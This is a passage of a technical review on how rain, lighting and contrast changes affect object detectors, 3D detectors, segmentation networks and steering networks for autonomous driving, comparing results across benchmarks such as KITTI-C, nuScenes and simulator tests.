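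Their summary figure is a loss of about 15% for detection. This is easy to misread as the cost of ordinary rain. Halder and colleagues themselves put moderate rain at roughly 10 mm per hour and heavy rain above 50, and say that rates over 200 usually last only a few minutes outside the tropics. (They also call 100 mm per hour "a typical autumn shower", which is hard to reconcile with those definitions.)

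Streaks and haze at 200 mm of rain per hour reduced detector accuracy by at most 30%, but in tests by Volk and colleagues, 80 mm per hour with darkening reduced it by over 94%. This suggests that darkness causes much of the loss, but doesn't prove it, because Volk and colleagues also put drops on the windscreen and used a stricter IoU threshold.

Halder and colleagues found much larger losses for segmentation networks, which they tested on Cityscapes, a set of labelled city street scenes. All six lost almost 60% or more in strong rain. ESPNet was among the top three on clean images but lost 85% at 200 mm of rain per hour and came last. Segmentation plausibly loses more because a detector can recognise a car from the parts between the streaks, while a segmentation network has to label the streaked pixels too. The rendering may also contribute, because Halder and colleagues assumed an exposure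 of 5 milliseconds for Cityscapes and 2 for KITTI, which makes the streaks in Cityscapes two and a half times as long for drops falling at the same speed.

### How close is artificial rain to real rain?

Halder and colleagues asked 35 people to rate how realistic the rain looked in 30 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.78, their rain 0.57 and the best of three earlier methods 0.41.

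*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020), a larger version of the study, compared the rendered rain with images from the translation method CycleGAN and with a hybrid that added rendered streaks to CycleGAN's wet-looking scenes. The 67 viewers gave real photographs a score of 0.77, CycleGAN 0.68, the hybrid 0.52 and rendered rain alone 0.44.

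Viewers preferred CycleGAN's images even though they showed hardly any falling rain and contained some impossible reflections, including one of a pole that wasn't there. People seem to judge rain largely by how wet the scene looks, which may affect a detector much less.

Both teams then tried real rain, using nuScenes, whose recordings are labelled as rainy or not. Halder and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's score fell from 19.5% on clear images to 10.1% on rainy ones, a relative drop of 48%. Tremblay and colleagues report a fall from 32.5% to 16.3% for another detector, YOLOv2, which is a drop of 50%. (One of their tables gives 24.7% and 11.1% for what seems to be the same test. The main text and a second table use the higher pair.)

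Real rain therefore halved the scores, although very little of it can have fallen at 200 mm per hour. According to Tremblay and colleagues, these images are dark and gloomy, with blurred drops on the lens and no visible falling rain. The streaks that both teams simulated therefore can't have caused the loss. Lens drops, poor light and wet roads are more likely causes, and neither team's simulated rain on KITTI includes any of them.

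Part of the gap could also come from differences between the scenes. The clear and rainy images show different streets and traffic, and the 609 rainy test images for YOLOv2 came from only 15 scenes. If those scenes contained more small or distant cars than the clear ones, YOLOv2 would have scored lower on them even in clear weather.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of rain is that rainy and clear images usually show different scenes. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a review, notes that artificial rain avoids this, because the clean and rainy images contain the same objects. But it tests detectors on BDD100K's real rainy images instead, because most methods of adding rain don't produce anything like what a moving car's camera records. The rain in these images is realistic, but the scenes again differ from those in the clear images.

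Tremblay and colleagues also tested YOLOv2 on nuScenes images with artificial rain. Rendered rain at 200 mm per hour lowered its score from 34.6% to 20.4%, a relative drop of 41%. The hybrid of CycleGAN and rendered rain lowered it to 7.5% at only 100 mm per hour, a drop of about 78%. The score on real rain lies between the two, so the hybrid looks too harsh. One reason could be that CycleGAN, which was trained on images with drops on the lens, tended to blur the whole picture, whereas real rain blurs only the distance.

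### Does retraining on artificial rain help in real rain?

Tremblay and colleagues retrained YOLOv2 on 1,000 nuScenes images with rendered rain, first at 25 mm per hour, then at 50 and 100. Starting with heavy or random rain had failed. In artificial rain at 200 mm per hour, a rate not used in training, the detector scored 31.0%, up from 20.4% before retraining. This recovered about 75% of the score lost to rain.

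In real rain, the gain was much smaller:

| Treatment of YOLOv2 | Score on clear images | Score in real rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Retraining on rendered rain | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| Retraining on CycleGAN images | 32.3% | 18.1% |
| Retraining on the hybrid | 30.6% | 19.7% |
| Removing the rain from the image first | 32.6% | 18.3% |

Tremblay and colleagues put the improvement from rendered rain at about 21% of the rainy score. It also recovers about 21% of the score lost to rain, compared with 75% in artificial rain. They call the improvements "still quite modest".

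Even this may overstate how much the rain helped. The 1,000 images were new to the detector and came from the same collection as the test images, so training on them could have helped even without the rain. Retraining another copy on the same images without rain would have shown how much the rain itself contributed, but the paper reports no such comparison.

Volk and colleagues doubled their KITTI training set with rainy and darkened copies, using rain of 30 to 80 mm per hour and brightness of 40% to 100%. For comparison, they trained other versions of the network on copies with Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel) or salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels). They ran the final test on 2,062 images of real heavy rain from their own drives and from YouTube dashcam videos.

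| Copies added to the training set | Faster R-CNN, real rain | YOLOv3, real rain | Faster R-CNN, clean KITTI | YOLOv3, clean KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 5.2% | 50.4% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 10.2% | 10.3% | 51.0% | 45.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 7.6% | 3.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% |
| Rain and darkening | 11.9% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 47.8% |

Training on simulated rain gave the best results and reduced accuracy on clean images by almost nothing. Training on plain Gaussian noise, which looks nothing like rain, gave 62% of the same improvement for Faster R-CNN and 70% for YOLOv3. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on degraded images of some kind, and simulating drops and streaks adds about two points of AP. Volk and colleagues report one result for each version, so it is hard to say how much of those two points would remain if the experiment were repeated.

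The retrained detectors still performed very poorly in absolute terms. Volk and colleagues also tested RRC, then seventh on KITTI's detection ranking. It scored 74.6% on clean KITTI images and 13.0% in real rain. We can't attribute the whole drop to rain, because the YouTube videos also came from different cameras and countries, and there is no dry-weather set from the same sources.

The real-rain scores also seem inconsistent. Volk and colleagues report a second measure, average accuracy, which divides correct detections by the total of correct detections, false detections and missed objects. The original Faster R-CNN has an average accuracy of 36% in real rain, which means that precision times recall is at least about 0.28. AP as usually calculated can't be lower than that product, yet the reported AP is 7.5%. The two measures must come from different ways of matching or averaging, so comparing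 the rows of the table with each other is safer than relying on the absolute values.

### Failures that depend on the car's position

A single AP for a whole test set also doesn't show where in the picture the failures occur. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool for mapping them. The tool pastes a picture of a car onto a photograph of a road and shrinks the car as it moves away towards the vanishing point. The user can also vary brightness, contrast and colour saturation, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per setting.

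Dreossi and colleagues sampled this space with a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling does. The tool can also search for failures more directly, by using earlier results to predict which untested settings are likely to produce a low score.

The published example tests two detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, on images of a Honda Civic placed at 1,000 points on a country road. SqueezeDet was mostly accurate but had a blind spot for cars on the right at middle distance. YOLO became less accurate as the car got farther away, and it missed cars on the far left.

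Those maps show failures by position only. The tool can also vary brightness and contrast, but Dreossi and colleagues give no results for either. Volk's and Halder's teams didn't test contrast separately on KITTI either, so its effect on these detectors is still an open question. Similar maps could help study it. If darkening an image mainly enlarges an existing blind spot, for example, a detector might miss cars in one lane while its average score hardly changes.

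### Four detectors compared in 2026

Pettersen and Zhu (2026) compared YOLOv5s, YOLOv11s, Faster R-CNN and Detectron2 in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*. They used 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, and none from KITTI. They added seven effects with Automold, the library that Zhong and colleagues had used for steering networks.

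Instead of measuring AP at fixed levels, they looked for the point at which each detector first fails:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and record the class and box of the object it recognises best.
2. Increase the effect in steps of 2.5%, from 0 to 100% of Automold's range.
3. Stop when the class changes or the new box no longer overlaps the original one enough.
4. Average the stopping points over all the images.

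A score of 100% means that the detector never failed. Like DeepRoad's rule for steering, the score measures how stable the output is, not whether it is correct.

Averaged over the seven effects, Faster R-CNN scored 71.9%, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. YOLOv11s was barely more robust than the older YOLOv5s. Detectron2's last place is hard to interpret because Detectron2 is a software library that can run several detectors, including Faster R-CNN.

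YOLOv5s first failed at an average rain level of 39.4%, and YOLOv11s at 40.3%. Pettersen and Zhu also found that the confidence of all four detectors dropped abruptly at about 40% and 60% rain. They attribute these drops to Automold because all the detectors reacted at the same points. Both YOLO averages are almost exactly at the first drop, so they may reflect Automold's settings more than the detectors themselves.

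Stopping at the first failure can also understate a detector's robustness. If a detector failed at random on one altered image in twenty at every strength, a 40-step test would stop on average at about 44% of full strength, even though the detector would still handle 95% of images correctly at full strength. This could matter for rain if each step scatters new streaks at random.

The brightness results seem to contradict those of Volk and colleagues, who found that only darkening hurt detection. Both YOLO versions first failed at about 25% of full brightening, but only at about 90% of full darkening. Two differences in method probably explain much of this. Pettersen and Zhu tracked only the best-recognised object in each image, which is likely to be large and clear, while the AP used by Volk and colleagues also counts small, distant cars that disappear sooner in the dark. Automold's full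 brightening may also go well beyond the 200% at which Volk and colleagues stopped. We can't tell from either result whether brightening or darkening is worse in general until both scales are converted into the same pixel values.

The studies agree more closely on which detector is most robust. Faster R-CNN never failed under brightening in Pettersen and Zhu's test, lost less than YOLOv3 in the tests by Volk and colleagues, and was one of the two most robust detectors in Halder and colleagues' rain tests. Pettersen and Zhu's method may overstate its robustness, because Faster R-CNN sometimes put several boxes on the same car, which gave it more chances of a match. Its advantage almost disappeared in nuScenes' real rain, where it lost 48% and YOLOv2 lost 50%.

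## How do 3D detectors and segmentation networks fare on altered KITTI scenes?

The detectors in the last section draw flat boxes on an image. Driving also requires the distance to each object, so a *3D detector* gives each object a 3D box with a heading, and with its position and size in metres. It can use camera images, laser scans or both. The laser scanner supplies its own light, so darkness has little effect on it, but raindrops scatter and absorb some of its pulses.

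AP is stricter for 3D boxes than for 2D ones. If the predicted box for a 4-metre-long car ahead is perfect except that it is x metres too far away, the IoU is (4 − x)/(4 + x), which falls below KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars once x exceeds about 0.7 metres. For a car 30 metres away, that is a distance error of just over 2%. A camera-only detector must estimate distance from a 2D image, so it could find every car and still score close to zero.

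### How KITTI-C adds weather to images and laser scans

KITTI-C is a set of altered KITTI recordings for testing 3D detectors. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 kinds of alteration and applies 24 of them to KITTI, each at five severity levels. The paper alters 3,769 of KITTI's labelled frames and leaves the other 3,712 for training. Four of the alterations simulate weather: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight.

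For rain, they draw streaks on the camera image with imgaug, which ignores depth. They then lay a grey layer with 30% opacity over the image and lower its brightness by 30%. Together, these steps should multiply the difference between any two pixels by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the image loses about half its contrast at every rain level, even the mildest, not counting the effect of the streaks.

The laser-scan simulation models how drops weaken and scatter the pulses, at rain rates from 0.2 to 7.29 mm per hour. Even the highest rate is below the 10 mm per hour that Halder and colleagues call moderate. The streaks in the camera images have a density setting instead of a rain rate, so the images and the laser scans may represent quite different rainfall intensities.

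The simulation of strong sunlight adds a drawn sun to the image and random errors to 1% to 5% of the laser points. This imitates glare from one direction, not a general brightening.

KITTI-C includes rain but doesn't test brightness or contrast separately. Its rainy images change both as well as adding streaks, so the scores don't show how much each change contributes. The same is true of fastai's *RandomRain*.

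### Scores in rain and strong sunlight

Dong and colleagues tested 11 detectors. These are their AP scores for cars in KITTI's middle difficulty category, averaged over the five levels, with the relative drop in brackets:

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Rain | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOKE | camera | 7.1% | 3.9% (44%) | 6.0% (15%) |
| PGD | camera | 8.1% | 3.1% (62%) | 7.1% (13%) |
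| ImVoxelNet | camera | 11.5% | 1.2% (89%) | 10.1% (12%) |
| SECOND | laser | 81.6% | 52.6% (36%) | 78.3% (4%) |
| PointPillars | laser | 78.4% | 36.2% (54%) | 62.3% (21%) |
| PointRCNN | laser | 80.6% | 51.3% (36%) | 62.8% (22%) |
| Part-A2 | laser | 82.5% | 41.6% (50%) | 76.5% (7%) |
| PV-RCNN | laser | 84.4% | 51.6% (39%) | 79.9% (5%) |
| 3DSSD | laser | 80.0% | 26.3% (67%) | 26.1% (67%) |
| EPNet | both | 82.7% | 36.3% (56%) | 69.7% (16%) |
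| Focals Conv | both | 85.9% | 41.3% (52%) | 81.0% (6%) |

The camera-only detectors score very low on this measure even in clear weather, so their relative drops amount to a few points at most, except for ImVoxelNet, which loses ten.

Adding a camera doesn't seem to protect laser-based detectors from rain. The two combined detectors average 38.8% in rain, compared with 43.3% for the six laser-only detectors, although they scored about three points higher without rain. They cope well when only the image changes, losing at most about five points to random noise. Rain, as Dong and colleagues point out, degrades the image and the laser data at once. Two detectors are a small sample, though, and *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption* (2024) criticizes earlier benchmarks for giving no reason for their choice of combined models.

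3DSSD loses two thirds of its score in simulated sunlight, which barely affects SECOND. 3DSSD works from a sample of the laser points, and perhaps the stray points that the sunlight adds replace real ones in that sample.

The large losses in rain are for cars. Four of the laser-only detectors were also scored on pedestrians, and their relative changes in rain range from a 4% drop to a 3% gain. KITTI accepts an IoU of 0.5 for pedestrians, so a slightly misplaced box still counts as a detection, which may explain part of the difference. This suggests that simulated rain makes these detectors misplace cars at least as often as it makes them miss cars.

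Dong and colleagues also compared artificial rain with real rain, using nuScenes, and concluded that the two had consistent effects, with a larger gap for camera-only detectors. Artificial rain lowered the four camera-only detectors' scores by 40% to 46%, while their scores on real rainy drives ranged from 3% lower to 7% higher than on sunny ones. Their scores fell by about half on real night drives. The rainy and sunny drives show different scenes, and these detectors had trained on nuScenes, which includes rainy drives, so a detector trained on sunny KITTI might do much worse in real rain. Still, a camera-only detector's score on KITTI-C is weak evidence of how it would do on a rainy day.

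### Does a detector that is better on clean data stay better in rain?

Dong and colleagues report that robustness is "highly correlated with the clean accuracy". If so, the ordinary KITTI ranking would already show which detectors are most robust, and there would be little need to test them in the rain.

Among the eight detectors that use a laser scanner, the correlation between clean AP and AP in rain is only 0.32. Across all 11 detectors it is 0.93, almost entirely because the camera-only detectors score about 10% at best and the others score about 80%. Focals Conv has the highest clean score, but SECOND, which is four points behind it on clean data, beats it by 11 points in rain. PointRCNN and 3DSSD are about half a point apart on clean data and 25 points apart in rain. The ranking of the three camera-only detectors reverses in rain.

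The claim holds up better for the measure Dong and colleagues had in mind, a detector's average accuracy over all the alterations. This average ranks the six laser-only detectors in almost the same order as clean data does. However, six of the 19 alterations that apply to laser scans are mild and lower SECOND's accuracy by less than 2.5 points each, so part of the average is close to a second measurement of clean accuracy.

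There is also a difference between keeping a high score and losing little. A detector that falls from 90% to 60% still beats one that falls from 60% to 50%, although it lost twice the share of its score. Both facts matter to someone choosing a detector, and clean accuracy predicts the first better than the second. For rain on KITTI-C it doesn't predict either well. (The relative drops need checking too. Dong and colleagues put PointRCNN's overall drop at 13.61%, the smallest of any laser-only detector, but the scores in their table give 15.9%.)

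### Brightness, darkness and rain in combined systems

Brightness and darkness do appear as separate tests in work by Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*. They altered KITTI data for seven systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner, and tested each alteration at three levels. They included rain and fog but not contrast. (They also call their data "KITTI-C", so two different sets share the name.)

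Their simulated rain is more consistent than Dong's because they set the same rate, 10, 25 or 50 mm per hour, for both sensors. For the camera, they used the rain model of Halder and colleagues. The project's code page, GitLink's *AI MSF Benchmark*, lists a depth image for each photograph and files of simulated drops among the required inputs.

The table gives the share of its clean score that each system kept, averaged over the three levels:

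| System | Task | Brighter | Darker | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | detection | 92% | 83% | 71% |
| FConv | detection | 96% | 84% | 81% |
| CLOCs | detection | 97% | 85% | 69% |
| JMODT | tracking | 92% | 75% | 79% |
| DFMOT | tracking | 95% | 77% | 84% |
| TWISE | depth completion | 99% | 88% | 56% |
| MDANet | depth completion | 99% | 86% | 62% |

(Depth completion means filling the gaps between laser points to get a distance for every pixel.)

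Darkening harmed every system more than brightening did, as Volk and colleagues also found for 2D bounding boxes. In these two tests, Gao and colleagues altered only the image, which would not have affected a laser-only detector, but the performance of the three detectors they tested fell by about 16% when the image was darkened.

The loss depends on how a system combines its sensors, and on whether it can use one without the other. FConv uses boxes from the camera image to choose where to search the laser scan, so if the camera misses a car, the laser data for it goes unused. CLOCs generates boxes from each sensor and checks whether they agree. When Gao and colleagues removed the image, both systems scored zero. They then gave CLOCs a shortcut that accepts confident laser detections on their own, and gave FConv a second set of guiding boxes drawn from the laser scan. Without an image, the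 repaired systems kept 94% and 99% of their clean scores.

To check that their rain was realistic, Gao and colleagues trained networks to tell real rainy recordings from clear ones, then tested them on the simulated rain. The networks labelled it as rain 98% of the time. But a network trained only on clear and rainy scenes may label anything murky as rain, so the evidence would be stronger if a network trained to tell simulated rain from real rain had failed.

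EPNet appears in both benchmarks, which use the same measure of AP, and it scores 82.7% on clean scenes in each. Its score falls to about 59% in Gao's rain and 36% in Dong's, even though Dong's laser rain is lighter at every level. For this detector on the same KITTI scenes, the choice of simulator therefore matters more than the rain rate. The grey layer and darkening in Dong's images could explain some of the gap, but not all of it, because Dong's laser-only detectors, which never see the image, also lost 36% or more. The two simulations of rain on the laser scan must differ too, although both teams started from a published method called LISA.

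### Newer results on KITTI-C

*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) reports the clearest recent improvement, adding repair modules to existing combined detectors without changing the detectors' weights. Its camera module raises the AP of Focals Conv by 19.7 points in rain, 20.1 in snow and 16.2 in fog. If the unrepaired detector scored the same 41.3% in rain as in Dong's tests, the repaired one scores about 61%, still 25 points below its clean score. Over all the alterations, repairing both sensors adds only 3.4 points, because most alterations other than rain, snow and fog did less damage to begin with.

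This result also helps explain why the combined detectors did poorly. Repairing the camera side alone recovers about 44% of what Focals Conv lost in rain, so a good part of the loss probably came from the image.

Researchers still mostly use Dong's measure. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports AP for cars at moderate difficulty, averaged over the five levels, and *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) does the same for rain, fog and strong sunlight. But studies that use the same measure may still test on different data. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a copy of the project's instructions, Dong and colleagues released the programs that alter the data, so each team has to generate its own images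 and scans. *Repair Before You Fuse* warns readers to consider differences in protocol when comparing its rankings.

*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains laser-only detectors on equal numbers of clean and altered KITTI scans. SECOND's score on altered scans rises from 62.2% to 67.1% and PointRCNN's from 61.0% to 64.4%. These figures combine six kinds of alteration at level 4 of 5, so they shouldn't be compared with the rain scores above. The gains look rather small given that the detectors trained on the same six kinds.

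### SegFormer on Virtual KITTI

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the segmentation network SegFormer on Virtual KITTI, which contains rendered copies of KITTI scenes. They trained it on sunny versions of three of the five scenes. They then tested it on another, scene 20, first using sunny images altered with PerturbationDrive and then using the game engine's renderings of the same scene in other weather. They measured performance by IoU averaged over the classes.

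On clean images SegFormer scored 0.66. Its average over the five levels of added brightness change was also 0.66, and so was its average for contrast. Even at the worst level of either, it scored 0.65. Rendered rain was a different matter:

| Rendered conditions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (clean) | 0.663 | 0.718 |
| Morning | 0.667 | 0.709 |
| Overcast | 0.669 | 0.707 |
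| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 |

Rain cost SegFormer 42% of its clean score. Morning, overcast and sunset light cost it nothing.

For the fine-tuning, Lambertenghi and colleagues took sunny images from a fourth scene, altered them with PerturbationDrive at the highest level and trained SegFormer on them for one pass. Rain was not among the alterations, yet the score in rain rose to 0.650, which reduced the relative drop from 42% to 9%. (Their text gives the new clean score as 0.78, but the table has 0.718.)

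The fourth scene was new to SegFormer, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more streets. The score on clean images rose by 0.055, which is a rough estimate of this effect. The score in rain rose by 0.265, nearly five times as much, so most of that gain probably came from the altered images. Fine-tuning another copy on the same scene, unaltered, would have settled this. All the test images also come from a single drive.

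### Why might rain hurt when a uniform change doesn't?

If a road pixel has a value of 100 and the neighbouring kerb pixel has a value of 110, adding 50 to both gives 150 and 160, which leaves the edge between them in the same place and just as strong. If a rain streak instead adds 40 to the road pixel alone, the values become 140 and 110, which creates a false edge three times as strong as the real one. Haze, by contrast, weakens real edges.

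That much is arithmetic. It is conjecture that SegFormer fails in rain for this reason, but three of its other results bear on the idea:

- In overcast light, which also has a grey sky and dull colours, the score didn't fall. The grey light that comes with rain is therefore unlikely to be the cause, which leaves the streaks, the haze and any change to the road surface.
- Random noise, which disturbs each pixel separately, did about as much damage as rendered rain. Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) lowered the average score to 0.41, and Gaussian noise to 0.43.
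- Dotted lines and black patches barely mattered, with scores of 0.65 or 0.66. A few marks on the picture aren't enough, so if streaks are to blame, it is probably because they are everywhere.

The improvement after fine-tuning also fits this explanation. The altered images included several kinds of noise, and training on them closed about three quarters of the performance gap between rain and sunshine but only a third of the gap between fog and sunshine. Perhaps SegFormer learned to ignore fine clutter, which helps with rain streaks but not with distant cars hidden by fog.

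The scoring method may also exaggerate the effect of rain, because each class counts equally in the average, however few pixels it covers. With ten classes, a drop in IoU from 0.6 to 0 for two thin classes, such as poles and signs, would lower the average by 0.12 even if the network still labelled every road and car pixel correctly.

These results do not show that every uniform change is harmless. PerturbationDrive's contrast setting raises contrast, while its fog filter, which reduces contrast and colour, lowered SegFormer's score to 0.29 at the worst level. The test did not include images too dark or flat for a person to make out. Contrast changes that did not affect SegFormer also disturbed a steering network when the PerturbationDrive team tested it in a driving simulator.

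## Do steering errors on recorded images predict how a car drives?

Steering errors on recorded images only partly predict how a car drives. In the tests that have compared the two, networks with large errors on recorded images usually also failed when they drove, but many networks with small errors left their lane too. Tests on recorded images can miss such failures because the network's steering never affects the next image.

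### How a car absorbs some errors and compounds others

The effect of a steering error depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the front wheels are off by an angle δ and nothing corrects them, the car follows a curve away from its proper path:

sideways shift ≈ δ × (v × t)² / (2 × L)

Here δ is in radians, v is the speed, t is the time and L is the distance between the front and rear axles. For a car with L = 2.7 metres at 30 km/h, a steady error of 1° shifts the car sideways by about 1.6 metres in 2.7 seconds, which takes it out of most lanes.

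Now suppose the network is 10° off on one frame and exactly right on the other 53 frames of those 2.7 seconds. The car's heading changes by at most about 1.5°, and the car drifts about 20 centimetres in the next second, which leaves plenty of time to steer back. But the MSE is about 1.9 square degrees for this harmless error and only 1.0 for the steady error that takes the car out of its lane.

A car can stay on the road despite a steady steering error, because each new image shows the car's changed position and the network can correct for it. Suppose that on a straight road the network steers 2° back towards the centre for every metre the car is off-centre, and that darkening the image adds a constant error of 1° to the left. The car drifts left until the correction cancels the error, half a metre from the centre, and stays there. If darkening also halves the correction to 1° per metre,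 the car settles one metre from the centre.

Real networks don't respond this evenly, and one that corrects too strongly will weave. But the example shows that an offline test can miss the weaker correction, because the network is 1° off in both cases on frames recorded from the middle of the lane.

### Do offline and closed-loop tests reach the same verdict?

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained a varied set of steering networks in the CARLA simulator and compared their offline errors with how well the networks drove. The correlation was weak. Two networks with the same offline error could drive very differently, and some with fairly high errors drove well.

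The correlation was especially low when the offline images came from the usual setup, a single forward-facing camera on an expert's drive. It improved when Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras facing 30° to the left and right. This makes sense because those images resemble what a car sees when it is pointing the wrong way, so they also test how the network corrects its course.

They also tried other ways of scoring the errors. One adds up the errors over several consecutive frames before discarding the sign, so errors of +1°, −1°, +1° and −1° cancel out, while four errors of +1° add up to 4°. The full version also multiplies each error by the car's speed. Some of these scores correlated over 60% better with driving than MSE did. The networks drove in different weather, but the main test of new conditions changed the town, light and rain together, so it doesn't isolate the effect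 of rain.

Ul Haq and colleagues call their comparison, presented in 2020, the first empirical study of offline against closed-loop testing. Codevilla's team had already compared the two, but by ranking whole networks. Ul Haq's team asked whether the two tests agree on if a network passes or fails in a given driving scenario, which is closer to what a safety tester needs to know.

The researchers connected two networks from Udacity's steering challenge, Autumn and Chauffeur, to PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They generated 50 random scenarios with different roads, traffic and weather, including rain, snow and fog. In the offline test, each network predicted steering angles for images, and the simulator calculated the correct angles from the path of the road. A network passed if its average error was below 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, the network drove the scenario itself and passed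 if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

The offline and driving verdicts differed in 22 of the 50 scenarios for Autumn and 17 for Chauffeur. Each time, the network passed offline and failed when it drove. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° on every frame, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

The same team repeated the experiment with 90 scenarios and a third network, Komanda, in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*:

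| Network | Passed both tests | Passed offline, failed driving | Failed offline, passed driving | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Of the 194 cases in which a network passed offline, it failed when driving in 150 (77%). The failure rate over all the scenarios was 83%, so a network that passed offline was only slightly more likely than average to drive safely. An offline failure was more informative, since the network also failed when driving in 74 of 76 cases. In the two exceptions, the offline error was barely over the limit, and Ul Haq's team found that the car stayed within its limit only because the road was short.

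With so many failures, some agreement between offline errors and failed drives would occur by chance. In the first experiment, Autumn failed 46 of its 50 drives. If offline errors were unrelated to driving, there would still be about a 6% chance that all 24 of its scenarios with large errors ended in failure. For Chauffeur, which failed 41 drives, the corresponding chance is only about 0.1%. The link therefore seems real but weak, since the rank correlation between offline error and distance from the lane's centre was below 0.5 for all three networks.

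The 2.5° limit also seems to make offline tests more lenient than necessary. Ul Haq's team chose it as the error that would take a car one metre off-centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This holds for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course. If the front wheels are 2.5° off, the car keeps turning and, by the formula above, would shift about four metres in that time. The limit for a one-metre shift would be about 0.6°.

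The team reports that halving the limit to 1.25° doesn't change the conclusions. A limit of 0.6° might, but not in a useful way. The three networks' average errors on real, sunny Udacity footage were between about 0.9° and 1.4°, so all of them would fail before any rain fell. A strict offline limit rejects almost everything, while a loose one passes networks that leave their lane. (These angles again assume that Udacity's steering scale runs to 25°.)

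The high failure rates may partly reflect the test conditions. All three networks had learned from real images but were driving in a simulator, sometimes in weather that was absent from their test footage. When simulated images were matched to real ones, Chauffeur's average error was more than 2.5° larger on the simulated images in about a third of cases. The simulator's graphics may therefore have caused many of its failures, and without a separate score for clear weather we can't tell how many were due to rain.

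Closed-loop tests are slow, with a single scenario taking up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate. The team therefore used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation to look for conditions in which the offline results could be trusted. No condition predicted agreement with an accuracy above 71%. Rain appeared in only one rule, for Komanda on roads without buildings, and under that rule the two tests agreed just 59% of the time. The most reliable rule was for Autumn on curved roads, where the two tests disagreed in 95% of cases.

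### Brightness, contrast and rain in driving simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues altered the camera images while a network was driving to see what brightness and contrast do separately. They trained one version of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator and another in Donkey Car, which simulates a radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale. Each version drove ten roads at five severity levels, for a total of 50 runs per alteration. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

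| Images | Udacity: runs finished | Udacity: jitter | Donkey Car: runs finished | Donkey Car: jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 2.8% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Brightness change | 92% | 12.2% | 96% | 10.4% |
| Contrast change | 90% | 16.4% | 52% | 13.8% |

(Jitter measures how quickly the car's distance from the lane's centre changes, relative to the width of the lane. It covers only the runs that the car finished.)

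Brightness changes caused few failures, but the car weaved about four times as much as on clean images. Contrast changes were worse, especially in Donkey Car, where 17 runs ended off the road and seven ran out of time. The same contrast filter had not changed SegFormer's score, so a result for one kind of network can't be assumed to hold for another.

Donkey Car finished 52% of its runs on average, but its network seems to have coped with some contrast changes and failed almost completely beyond a certain point. Only two sets of results fit the published spread across the five contrast levels. In both, the car finished at least 18 of 20 runs at its two best levels and at most three of 20 at its two worst. This assumes that the column labelled as a standard deviation is really a scaled variance, which also fits the other rows.

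It is unclear why changing the contrast hurt driving so much more in one simulator than in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to the physics, because the Udacity simulator models tyre grip while Donkey Car calculates the car's new position directly from the commands. But the two networks had also learned from different images, and either difference could be responsible. The rankings of other alterations also differed between the simulators. Swapping or inverting the colours left 24% of runs intact in Udacity and 82% in Donkey Car.

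They tested rain only in the Udacity simulator, which has its own weather effects. This test used another version of DAVE-2 and a harder set of roads, some of them very unlike those in training. The network finished 42% of the roads in rain, but only 64% in clear weather. They list 15 roads, although the percentages and failure counts fit 14, with eight failures in rain and five in clear weather. Three extra failures are too few to measure the effect of rain precisely.

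Darkness did more harm. In a scene lit as if by moonlight, the network finished three of 14 roads (21%). The 5% published for an even darker, overcast scene must be a misprint, because the seven failures listed beside it would give 50%.

After fine-tuning, the network finished 78% of the roads in clear weather, in rain and by moonlight alike. To get the new training data, Lambertenghi and colleagues:

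1. let the original network drive two new roads while PerturbationDrive altered its images;
2. ran a conventional controller in the background, which knew the exact course of the road and recorded the correct steering for every position the car reached;
3. trained the network on these images and corrections for one pass.

Besides exposing the network to altered images, this fine-tuning gave it examples of recovery. The network's own mistakes took the car to bad positions, and the controller recorded how to recover from each of them. Footage of good driving lacks these examples. The improvement in rain could therefore come from learning to recover rather than from learning to interpret rainy images. The rise in clear weather from 64% to 78% suggests that at least part of it did. A second network, fine-tuned in the same way on unaltered images, would have separated the two effects.

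The improvement came with more jitter, which rose from 2.3% to 5.2% in clear weather. Some of that increase may reflect the harder roads that the car now finished, since the jitter figure excludes failed runs.

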